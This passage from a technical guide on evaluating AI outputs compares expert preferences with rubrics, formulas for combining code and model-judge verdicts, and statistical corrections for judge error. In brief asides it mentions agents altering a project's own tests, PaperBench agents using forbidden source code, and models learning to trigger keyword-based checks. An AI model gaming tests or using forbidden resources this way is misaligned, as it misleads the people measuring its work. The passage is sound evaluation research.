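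There are also reasons to doubt that the lawyers were responding only to legal quality. According to the paper's own appendix on limitations, the prompts may have left stylistic signs of each level that a reader could notice without assessing the substance. A statistical model given only surface features, such as word count, sentence length and number of headings, predicted the lawyers' choices with a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years' experience chose the higher level 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those with 20 years or more. The senior group had only seven members, but if the labels tracked what experienced lawyers value, we would expect it to choose the higher level more often than the junior one. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the labels 89 per cent of the time, far more often than the lawyers did, but this is also hard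 to interpret because it may just be better at recognising what the prompt asked for.

Other studies have found that appearance affects comparisons. *SurveyLens* (2026) suggests that section titles and headings partly influenced experts who compared the content of literature surveys. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), model judges were told to consider only whether a response followed its instructions, but they still favoured assertive, wordy or flattering text, and more so when choosing between two responses than when scoring each one. By contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that long answers gained no advantage when models scored them against a rubric.

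Another problem, noted in the appendix, is that all six traits rose and fell together. A real memo may be thorough but unclear, and a rubric might handle such trade-offs better than an overall impression does. In a follow-up, the researchers mixed the trait levels within each answer and had GPT-5.4 grade 1,500 pairs. Direct preferences still did better than rubric scores, by 58 to 45 per cent. This answers the objection for GPT-5.4, but the objection still stands for lawyers.

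The study shows convincingly that lawyers noticed a difference between the answers and that Harvey's rubrics mostly missed it. It gives weaker evidence that the difference was one of legal quality. The tasks came from the litigation and transactional work of large American firms, so the result may not hold for criminal or family law, or in other countries.

### Evidence from school essays

Examiners have long disagreed about why comparative judgement works, but its supporters say that people are better at comparing two things than at placing one on a scale. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. Crowdworkers were right 73 per cent of the time when they sorted students' short answers into categories, and 86 per cent when they compared the same answers.

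Benton and Gallacher offered a different explanation in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018). They pointed out that an essay usually gets one mark but is compared many times, so studies rarely give the two methods the same number of judgements. They used 150 essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. In one study, examiners had compared the essays in pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. In another, 17 markers had each marked all 150. Benton and Gallacher rebuilt every comparison from the marks, counting the essay a marker had scored higher as the winner. The rebuilt comparisons predicted the pupils' other English results about as well as the real ones did. On this evidence, the advantage of comparative judgement comes from collecting many judgements and correcting for strict and lenient markers.

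That can't be the whole explanation for JudgmentBench, where both methods had the same number of judgements and the rubrics still did worse. The difference may lie in the marking instructions. A GCSE mark scheme describes levels of quality. For example, the one reproduced in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) gives 13 to 16 marks to writing in which "Vocabulary is precise and subtle". A marker who applies that description is already making an overall judgement, whereas a list of facts that a memo must mention leaves much less room for one. If this is right, a tester who wants a rubric score to reflect overall quality should include a few graded scales that describe it.

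The school research also weakens the claim that comparison saves time. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 100 legal answers, that means 500 comparisons, since each one covers two answers. At JudgmentBench's median times, the comparisons would take 16 hours, while scoring each answer once with a rubric would take about eight. Comparison took less time in JudgmentBench because there were only three answers to rank at a time.

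The lawyers' speed is a reason for caution. Benton and Gallacher's examiners averaged 3.5 minutes on a pair of 500-word essays, which is close to normal reading speed. At that rate, the lawyers would have read fewer than 600 words across both answers in their 1.92 minutes. They saw each answer in two pairs and could rely partly on memory the second time, but many of them probably skimmed.

### GDPval

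Experts took much longer to grade work for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, averaging over an hour per comparison. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations and pairs each task with a finished piece of work by an experienced professional. For the 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and its source files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The main score is the share of AI outputs that the experts judged as good as the professional's work or better. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent.

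Including a professional's work partly makes up for the missing pass mark, because it gives the ranking a familiar reference point. OpenAI can also replace the human work with something stronger once models regularly beat it. But a win shows only that the output was better than one person's attempt, which may have had faults.

The experts also wrote down their reasons, which a preference alone doesn't provide. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions. Developers can act on these findings, though the reasons cover only what each expert chose to mention.

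Agreement between the experts was only 71 per cent, even with an hour per comparison. This measure counts a win against a tie as half, and two people who picked winners at random would score 50 per cent. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 had 66 per cent agreement with the experts, and less when it assessed strong OpenAI models. The experts may sometimes have guessed which system had produced a piece of work, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The method also takes a lot of expert time, because nine comparisons per task come to 1,980 for each model.

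### When to use each method

Direct preferences are better than rubric scores for deciding which of a few systems does better work overall, especially if experts recognise quality more easily than they can describe it. For example, a law firm could use them to choose between two products. Preferences also suit work on which experts legitimately disagree. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) collects several attorneys' choices among the same legal responses and proposes separate rankings for individual attorneys. Rubric writers, by contrast, have to settle such disagreements before grading starts.

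A rubric is better than a direct preference for deciding whether a particular output is fit to send, finding out what is wrong with it, or checking for a known and serious error. Lawyers in a hurry might prefer an elegant memo that misstates a filing deadline, but a criterion on the deadline would catch the error. A rubric can also score a new output without comparing it to another. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a tester can work out a preference from two rubric scores but can't tell from a preference which criteria each output met.

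Rubric scores and direct preferences can be used together. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both rated and compared the same paintings. Their preferences were more consistent than their ratings, so the researchers used the preferences to set the order and the ratings with high agreement to fix the scale. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives the rubric to a model judge that compares two pieces of GDPval work. For legal memos, it would be sensible to use a short rubric to remove any with serious errors, then give several lawyers enough time to read and compare the rest.

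## Combining code checks and rubric criteria in one score

Many tasks need both kinds of grader. Code can check the APR in a loan advertisement, but a person or a model judge has to decide whether a borrower would understand the text. The tester then has several verdicts, but usually needs a single score to rank systems or decide whether an output is fit to use.

### Formulas for combining verdicts

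Let c be 1 if the output meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the criterion's weight. These are the main ways of combining n criteria:

- **All must pass:** score = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- **Weighted sum:** score = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)
- **Gate and rubric:** score = g × R, where g is 1 if the output passes every gate and 0 otherwise, and R is the weighted sum of the other criteria
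- **Sequence:** score = the code's verdict if the code can decide, otherwise the model judge's verdict if the judge is sure, otherwise an expert's verdict

The formula can matter as much as the criteria. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a model extracts a person's name and email address, and its output is scored as (name + email) / 2. An output with the right name but the wrong address can still score 0.5. It would score 0 with name × email, which the same tool allows.

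A weighted sum can also include penalties. Rao and Callison-Burch add up the positive and negative points, divide by the total of the positive weights, and set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. In the rubric for the loan question, a reply that earned all 8 points but lost 4 for inventing a charge would score (8 − 4) / 8 = 0.5. If the penalty were 8 points, no reply that invented a charge could score above 0, so a large enough penalty works as a gate.

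The tester also has to decide what happens to criteria that don't apply. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents that build financial spreadsheets, drops these criteria and shares their weight among the others in the same category. Without this rule, a spreadsheet could lose or gain points for something the task didn't require.

### A wrong APR in the loan advertisement

Suppose an AI system writes, "Borrow $20,000: 36 monthly payments of $635.99. 9.39% APR (9% interest plus a $400 loan fee)." The APR should be 10.39%, and everything else is right. The lender grades it with this rubric:

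| Criterion | Grader | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the required terms | Code | 1 | Yes |
| Labels the rates correctly | Code | 1 | Yes |
| Gives the correct monthly payment | Code | 1 | Yes |
| Gives an APR within the legal tolerance | Code | 1 | No |
| Makes the APR at least as noticeable as the interest rate | Model judge | 3 | Yes |
| Makes clear why the two rates differ | Model judge | 3 | Yes |

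The lender can't legally publish this advertisement, but its weighted sum is 0.9, a score that would suit a good advertisement with a small flaw. If the four code checks are gates, the advertisement scores 0.

Real rubrics can also give a high score to work with a wrong answer. In *MBABench-2.0*, the accuracy of the final calculation has the largest weight of the 129 criteria, but that is only 10.36 per cent when all of them apply. A spreadsheet that failed only this criterion would score almost 90 per cent. In practice, a wrong result will often come with other mistakes, so few spreadsheets with a wrong answer are likely to score that high.

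*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests a simple test of whether a requirement essential to the task carries enough weight. The rubric's author works out what an output would score if it failed that requirement and met all the others. For the APR, that score is 90 per cent, so the author should raise the requirement's weight or add a gate.

*KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise the real problem in a professional task, argues for gates in general because expert work depends on several things all being right. A financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it is written up, and partial credit would reward the writing. Anthropic, however, recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better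 than one that fails immediately.

Weighted scores and strict scores suit different uses. A developer who wants to know whether an agent is improving needs to see partial progress, while a lender deciding whether to publish a response needs to know if it failed any criterion, such as one on the APR. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, therefore reports both scores, calculated from the same verdicts. The strict score is 1 only if the response meets every criterion.

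### Softer gates

With a plain gate, every output that fails the code checks scores 0, and an output that passes them can also score 0. If an advertisement passes all four code checks but the judge rejects both of the other criteria, g × R = 1 × 0 = 0, the same score as an advertisement with a false APR. Mind2Web 2, a benchmark for agents that search the web, has a rule with this weakness, according to *PPT-Eval*. The score is 0 if any critical item fails, and otherwise it is the average of the non-critical items.

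*KWBench* avoids this by giving credit for passing the gate:

score = 0 if any mandatory criterion fails, otherwise 0.40 + 0.35 × G + 0.25 × I

Here G is the share of "good-to-have" criteria that the output meets, and I is the share of "ideal" ones. *PPT-Eval* gives partial credit for the critical items too, and uses a setting of 0.3 to limit the penalty for failing non-critical ones.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, separates gates from "blockers". Failing a gate, for instance by altering the project's own tests, gives a score of 0. Failing a blocker caps the score, for example at 0.60. If the lender treated the APR as a blocker with that cap, the advertisement would score min(0.9, 0.6) = 0.6. This keeps it below sound advertisements but above one with several faults. The cap is useful for measuring progress, but a reader who sees 0.6 can't tell whether the advertisement has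 one serious fault or several minor ones. *DeliverBench* (2026), which covers long professional projects, gives its fatal gates no weight and checks them separately from the points.

Outputs that pass a gate can be scored quite precisely. In the machining task described earlier, the agent's program scores 0 if the tool would collide with something. For programs that pass, Sun and colleagues calculate the score as 0.70 times the share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the reference, plus 0.30 times the share within 2 mm. A part with 80 per cent of its surface within 0.3 mm and all of it within 2 mm scores 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86.

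### When the gate is wrong

Now suppose the system writes a correct advertisement that gives the repayment terms as "36 monthly payments of $31.80 per $1,000 borrowed". This wording is lawful, but `payment_correct` rejects it because the developer forgot to allow for it. The weighted sum is again 0.9, which is now close to the correct score, while the gate wrongly gives the advertisement 0.

An error like this matters more as the system improves. Suppose the gate catches every wrong figure but also rejects 3 per cent of correct advertisements. If 5 advertisements in 100 are wrong, the gate rejects those 5 and about 2.9 correct ones, so 36 per cent of its zeros are undeserved. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, about 75 per cent of the zeros are undeserved.

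Strict grading can understate a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found overly rigid number matching, ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95 per cent. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from the changes to grading.

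It makes sense to reserve gates for failures that make the work useless, and to test each gate on varied correct outputs first. *KWBench* ties every mandatory criterion to a particular failure and its consequence. *Hy-MultiTurn* uses gates only for faults that are either present or absent, because a gate would treat one missed detail the same as twenty.

### How errors add up

Requiring every criterion to pass is like making each one a gate. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, and the grader wrongly fails each one 3 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that a perfect answer passes all 20 is

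0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

If an answer must pass all 20 criteria, and a grader wrongly fails a perfect answer on each criterion 3 per cent of the time, the grader rejects almost half of all perfect answers when its errors are independent. To pass 90 per cent of them, it would have to cut its false rejects to about 0.5 per cent per criterion. More perfect answers pass if the errors tend to occur together. If the grader always fails either all 20 criteria or none, 97 per cent of perfect answers pass.

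With an equally weighted sum, the same errors lower a perfect answer's average score only to 0.97. But if the tester then sets a pass mark, real faults can get through. The next table adds the assumption that the grader misses a real fault 10 per cent of the time:

| Rule | Perfect answer passes | Answer with one real fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 criteria must pass | 54% | 6% |
| At least 18 of the 20 must pass | 98% | 90% |
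| The 3 essential criteria must pass | 91% | 9%, if the fault is in an essential criterion |

The third rule is usually the best compromise. It ignores faults in the other 17 criteria, but those can still lower the rubric score.

A thoroughly tested code check may almost never reject good work, so several of them can serve as gates with little risk. A model judge with the error rates in the previous sections is a riskier gate. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* limits the effect of judge errors by using a judge in only ten of its 100 tasks, where the judged criteria have 8.5 per cent of the weight on average.

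### Code first, then a judge, then an expert

In a sequence, a second grader looks only at some of the first one's verdicts. Since answer checkers in mathematics err mostly by rejecting right answers, the usual arrangement is to send their rejections to a model judge. Let r₁ and f₁ be the shares of right and wrong answers that the code accepts, and let r₂ and f₂ be the shares that the judge accepts among those the code rejected. Then:

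- right answers accepted = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂
- wrong answers accepted = f₁ + (1 − f₁) × f₂

The judge can only add acceptances, so neither figure can fall. Huang and colleagues measured this on several sets of mathematics answers. On the hardest set, their precision and recall figures imply the following counts for every 1,000 right answers:

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
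|---|---|---|
| Code alone (Math-Verify) | 877 | 11 |
| Code, then Qwen2.5-1.5B | 920 | 48 |
| Code, then general-verifier | 976 | 20 |

The general-purpose Qwen model recovered 43 right answers but also accepted 37 wrong ones, which is a poor trade-off. The other judge, a model of about the same size trained to check answers, recovered 99 right answers and accepted only 9 wrong ones. On the three easier sets, precision stayed above 97 per cent with either judge.

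Running the code first also keeps the model from wrongly rejecting easy cases. A small DeepSeek model alone recognised only 72.1 per cent of the right answers in the hardest set. When the code ran first, it accepted 87.7 per cent of them, and the model raised the total to 90.3 per cent. Huang and colleagues say that small models can overthink simple comparisons.

Using a judge after code checks adds a moderate amount of time because the judge sees only part of the work. Gupta and Joshi describe one such sequence that added 6 per cent to the time for each training step, and another that added 25.7 per cent to total training time. They also note that studies of stronger checkers rarely report how many wrong answers the new checker accepts, so readers usually can't tell whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

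The order of the graders should depend on which way the first one errs. Software tests can accept wrong solutions, so it may be more useful for a judge to review what they accept. The combined acceptance rate is then the product of the two graders' rates, r₁ × r₂ for right solutions and f₁ × f₂ for wrong ones. Datacurve estimates that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accept 76 per cent of right solutions and 8.5 per cent of wrong ones. If a judge then accepted 95 per cent of the right solutions that passed and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, the two graders together would accept 72 per cent of all right solutions and 1.7 per cent of all wrong ones. The judge would remove most of the false accepts but would not recover the 24 per cent of right solutions that the tests had rejected.

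An expert can take the cases that neither grader settles, provided both graders can decline to give a grade. The code can return "refer to a person" when it can't read a figure, and Anthropic recommends letting a model judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Suppose the code settles 700 of 1,000 advertisements, the judge settles 250 more, and an expert spends five minutes on each of the other 50. That takes the expert about four hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. But the expert never sees an advertisement that the code graded wrongly instead of referring, so the tester should also have someone check a sample of the settled cases.

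### PaperBench's tree of requirements

Large tasks can have too many criteria for one list. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI's researchers wrote each rubric with one of the replicated paper's authors, and together the rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements.

Each rubric is a tree. The top item is the whole replication, the branches are its main contributions, and each branch divides further until an expert could check a single requirement in under 15 minutes. A model judge grades only these final items, called leaves. Every other item's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it:

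score of an item = Σ (weight × score of each item below it) / Σ weights

Suppose a paper has two experiments, with weights of 3 and 1. For the first, the rubric gives a weight of 1 to writing the code, 1 to running it and 2 to matching the paper's result. An agent writes and runs the code correctly but gets a different result, and it never attempts the second experiment. The first experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and the replication scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.375.

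The tree makes weights easier to set, because the author only has to compare neighbouring items. But it can also hide how much each leaf counts. Matching the first experiment's result is worth 3/4 × 2/4 = 37.5 per cent of the total, but this figure isn't written in the rubric. Adding another leaf to the same branch would reduce that share.

PaperBench also has gates. The agent must supply a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs all its experiments, and the testers run it on a fresh computer. If the script is missing, the submission scores 0 on every leaf about running code or matching results. In the example, that would lower the score from 0.375 to 0.19. An agent that uses a forbidden source, such as the paper authors' own code, scores 0 overall. This happened in 10 of 646 runs.

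Matching a paper's results would be enough to prove a replication, but Starace and colleagues included the rubric's other leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. The best agent in their main comparison in 2025 averaged 21.0 per cent. An agent can earn points for code that never produces a correct result, so this score doesn't mean that it replicated a fifth of the papers.

A cheaper version of the test grades only the written code, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85 per cent. For the one model compared, its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with those from the full test, so whether code looks right to a judge is apparently a weak predictor of whether the experiments work.

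Grading one submission on the full test took a person tens of hours. The model judge cost about $66 per submission and had an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades.

### HERO: a rule sets the band and a model ranks within it

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes HERO, a reward developed at Meta for training models in mathematics. HERO does not use a rubric. It combines a rule-based answer checker with a reward model, which is trained to give better responses higher scores.

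On 750 responses to problems with awkward answer formats, the best of three rule checkers accepted 68.4 per cent of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 91.7 per cent of the right answers but also 46.4 per cent of the wrong ones. HERO therefore relies on the rule for correctness and uses the reward model for finer distinctions:

- if the rule rejects the response: reward = −α + 2α × s
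- if the rule accepts it: reward = 1 − β + 2β × s

Here s is the response's position among the responses to the same problem that got the same verdict from the rule, from 0 for the lowest reward-model score to 1 for the highest. The constants α and β set the width of the two bands. With both at 0.05, four responses might get these rewards:

| Response | Rule's verdict | Reward model's score | HERO's reward |
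|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reject | 2 | −0.05 |
| B | Reject | 6 | 0.05 |
| C | Accept | 3 | 0.95 |
| D | Accept | 7 | 1.05 |

The reward model scores B higher than C, but B's combined score stays below C's because the rule puts them in different bands. The small differences within each band are useful because the training method compares responses to the same problem. If those responses all pass or all fail the rule, a plain 0 or 1 can't distinguish between them.

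Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with several rewards and tested it on four sets of easily checked problems and on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that rule checkers handle badly:

| Training reward | Easily checked problems | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Rule alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Best weighted sum of the two | 58.7% | 61.4% |
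| HERO, all problems weighted equally | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The weighted sum was hardly better than the rule alone. The full version of HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely, so the fourth row is a fairer test of the bands alone. The bands still did better than the weighted sum. But when a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, was trained on the same problems, it scored lower on HardVerify-Math with HERO (28.4 per cent) than with the rule alone (31.6 per cent).

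HERO also gives little reward to a correct answer that the rule rejects. With these settings, that answer gets at most 0.05, while any answer the rule accepts gets at least 0.95. A judge that reviews rejected answers could give the correct ones full credit, but it might also accept more wrong answers.

### ExecRubrics: writing the rubric as a program

Even a weighted sum with gates can't express some rules. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a grader should penalise a reply that recommends amoxicillin without a warning, but the same recommendation may be fine for someone else. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) turns rubrics into Python programs, which can contain conditions, alternatives and penalties like this one.

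A language model writes one function for each criterion, and the program then runs without any model. If fᵢ is the function's score for a response, mᵢ is the highest score the function can give and pᵢ is the criterion's points, and all the points are positive, then:

score = Σ pᵢfᵢ / Σ pᵢmᵢ

Dhole and colleagues tested nine such rubrics, written by three models with and without language-processing tools. Each grader had to pick the better of two responses. These are the percentages of correct choices on HealthBench, on a set of arguments (ArgQuality) and on general assistant replies (HelpSteer):

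| Grader | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64 | 90 | 79 |
| Written rubric, Qwen3-30B as judge | 52 | 76 | 62 |
| Best executable rubric | 53 | 91 | 75 |
| Worst executable rubric | 40 | 67 | 58 |

On HealthBench, the best program did not do meaningfully better than the written rubric, and with 255 pairs, neither result is clearly different from guessing. GPT-5.5 was 11 points ahead. The programs implemented five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, so this didn't test the detailed criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Criteria that name a particular drug or symptom might be easier to turn into code.

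The much better result on arguments overstates the programs' advantage over the written rubric. The judge using the rubric could answer only yes or no to each criterion, which can produce ties, and ties counted as wrong. When a smaller Qwen model scored each criterion from 1 to 10, it was right 90.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best program. It is also easier to identify the best program after the test than before it, and the worst program scored 24 points lower.

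Speed is the clearest advantage of code checks. The fastest programs took about 0.009 seconds per comparison, while the judge with the written rubric took 192 times as long. Anyone can also read the code to see why a response got its score. One function that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for HealthBench sets a maximum of 20 points, but a tester who adds up its parts will find that they total only 19, so even a perfect response can't get full marks.

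The code also shows that some of the functions measure little. GPT-5.5's program for judging arguments searches for words such as "because", "therefore" and "evidence". These words may be more common in good arguments, but a writer can also put them in a bad one. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trigger such checks if developers used them as a training reward.

For most rubrics, it would be safer to let code combine the verdicts and keep a judge for criteria that depend on meaning. The loan advertisement's rubric could look like this:

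```
score(ad, loan):
    if the program cannot interpret a figure in ad:
        return REFER TO A PERSON
    for check in [required_terms, rate_label, payment_correct, apr_correct]:
        if check(ad, loan) is FAIL: return 0
    points = 3 * judge(ad, "APR at least as noticeable as interest rate")
           + 3 * judge(ad, "clear why the two rates differ")
    return points / 6
```

The advertisement with the 9.39% APR gets 0. The one that quotes payments per $1,000 goes to a person if the program detects that it can't treat $31.80 as a monthly payment on the whole loan.

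## Correcting automatic grades with a sample of expert grades

The final score reflects the graders' mistakes no matter how a tester combines the verdicts. Experts can't regrade thousands of outputs, but if they grade a couple of hundred, the tester can estimate how often the automatic grader passes bad outputs and fails good ones, then correct the pass rate. The tester still won't know which verdicts are wrong among the outputs the experts didn't grade.

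### Working back from the observed pass rate

Let θ be the share of outputs that are right, a the false accept rate and r the false reject rate. The grader passes the right outputs that it doesn't reject and the wrong ones that it accepts, so the observed pass rate p is

p = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)a = a + θ(1 − a − r)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They point out that the raw score is too high when θ is below a / (a + r) and too low when θ is above it, so the same judge can overstate a weak model's score and understate a strong model's.

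Suppose a judge grades 2,000 replies to loan questions from each of two models, and experts measure its error rates on each model's replies:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 72% | 70% |
| False accept rate | 15% | 5% |
| False reject rate | 8% | 12% |
| Corrected pass rate | (0.72 − 0.15) / 0.77 = 74% | (0.70 − 0.05) / 0.83 = 78% |

The correction turns model A's two-point lead into a four-point deficit. Perhaps the judge passes model A's mistakes more often because they are more fluent, and fails some of model B's correct replies because they are terse.

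But the error rates are estimates. If they come from 100 right and 100 wrong replies by each model, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 3.2 points for model A and 3.4 for model B. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for model B's lead runs from about −5 to +13 points. So after the correction there is no longer evidence that model A is better, but it isn't established that model B is better either.

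### Why each model needs its own error rates

Reusing the judge's error rates from one model to correct another model's score can make the comparison misleading. If the tester applied model A's rates to model B, model B's corrected score would be (0.70 − 0.15) / 0.77 = 71 per cent, and model A would still appear to be ahead.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this among biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its confidence interval ran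 from −64 to +53 points.

That interval is so wide because the denominator, 1 − a − r, was only about 0.09 for Gemma. It is the difference between the rates at which the judge passes right and wrong answers. If both error rates are 45 per cent, the denominator is 0.10, so a chance error of one point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. At zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about how many are right. Gupta and Joshi describe how the same quantity affects training. In experiments with code, models learned more slowly as it shrank, learned nothing at zero and got worse below zero.

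A judge's error rates can also mislead when they come from harder outputs than the ones being scored. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured judges' error rates on a full test set and used them to correct scores on easier subsets. The corrections overcompensated, and the paper kept the raw figures as its main results.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different method corrects the average directly, without estimating the two error rates. Prediction-powered inference takes the average automatic grade and adds the average difference between the expert's grade and the automatic grade on the sample:

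estimate = average automatic grade + average of (expert grade − automatic grade)

Suppose the judge grades 2,000 of model A's replies and passes 72 per cent. The judge and an expert then both grade another 200 replies, chosen at random from the same source. Among those 200, the expert passes 12 that the judge failed and fails 8 that the judge passed. The average difference is (12 − 8) / 200 = +0.02, so the estimated corrected pass rate is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, or 74 per cent.

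Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate, which has one part for each average. A yes-or-no grade that is positive 72 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The differences are +1, −1 or 0, and 20 of the 200 aren't zero, so their variance is 20/200 − 0.02² = 0.0996. The standard error is therefore

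√(0.2016 / 2,000 + 0.0996 / 200) ≈ 0.024

The expert passed 148 of the 200 replies, which is also 74 per cent, but the standard error of an estimate from the expert's grades alone is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200) ≈ 0.031. Using the judge's grades as well lowers the standard error because they usually match the expert's, so the differences between the two sets of grades vary less than the expert's grades do.

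There is also a tuned version, called PPI++, that gives the judge's grades a weight λ:

estimate = average expert grade + λ × (judge's average on the 2,000 − judge's average on the 200)

If the 200 happened to be easier than the rest, the judge's average on them would probably be higher too, and the last term would lower the estimate. With λ = 1 this is the plain method. The tuned version chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate falls back on the expert's grades. Here are the results for the same data:

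| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 74% | 3.1 points | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 74% | 3.1 points | 206 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 74% | 2.4 points | 321 |
| Tuned version | 74% | 2.2 points | 406 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction is almost no more precise here than using the expert grades alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. Prediction-powered inference also works directly on scores with many values, such as rubric totals.

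The Rogan-Gladen correction does better than prediction-powered inference when the share of right answers in the expert sample differs from the share in the outputs being scored. If half the replies in the sample were right instead of 74 per cent, the average difference would be 0.5 × 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.15 = −0.035, and prediction-powered inference would report 68.5 per cent. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 74 per cent, because it uses separate error rates for right and wrong replies. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But this advantage depends on the error rates staying the same, and Fiedler's biology case shows that they may change. If the tester can draw a random sample of each model's outputs, the tuned method is the better default.

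### Results on real grades

Both research groups tested their methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' responses. In Lee and colleagues' main test, the correction reduced the bias for all six models. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true win rate at least 95 per cent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Chen and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10 per cent of the votes, or about 41 to 49 per comparison, to correct two judges. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits. In several comparisons, intervals based on the judge alone never contained the true win rate. The tuned method's 90 per cent intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction.

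However, by the usual formula, that many human votes alone would give intervals of only about 23 to 26 points. The judges were too weak on this task to save any human effort. With their own correction, Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena gave more precise results than human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to improve precision on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

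The tuned method can also fail when the judge is very poor. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, which is outside that interval.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows why automatic grades can need correcting even when they agree well with expert grades. A panel of six models graded 860 student essays on four topics. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, its agreement with trained raters was "substantial" (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The panel's scores showed a highly significant difference between topics, but the raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference. The panel had marked one topic too generously and another slightly too harshly, which an overall kappa doesn't reveal. After correction,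 the difference was no longer significant. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples, the corrected test found a significant difference 5 per cent of the time, as expected by chance.

Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing judge-based scores report whether and how the scores were corrected, the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and whether those rates are the same for all the models.

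### Choosing the expert sample

Experts should grade a random sample of the outputs being scored, drawn separately for each model. When the tester compares models on the same tasks, Arawjo advises having experts grade every model's output on each sampled task. The sample must exclude any examples used to write or adjust the judge's prompt, because a judge tuned on those examples will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

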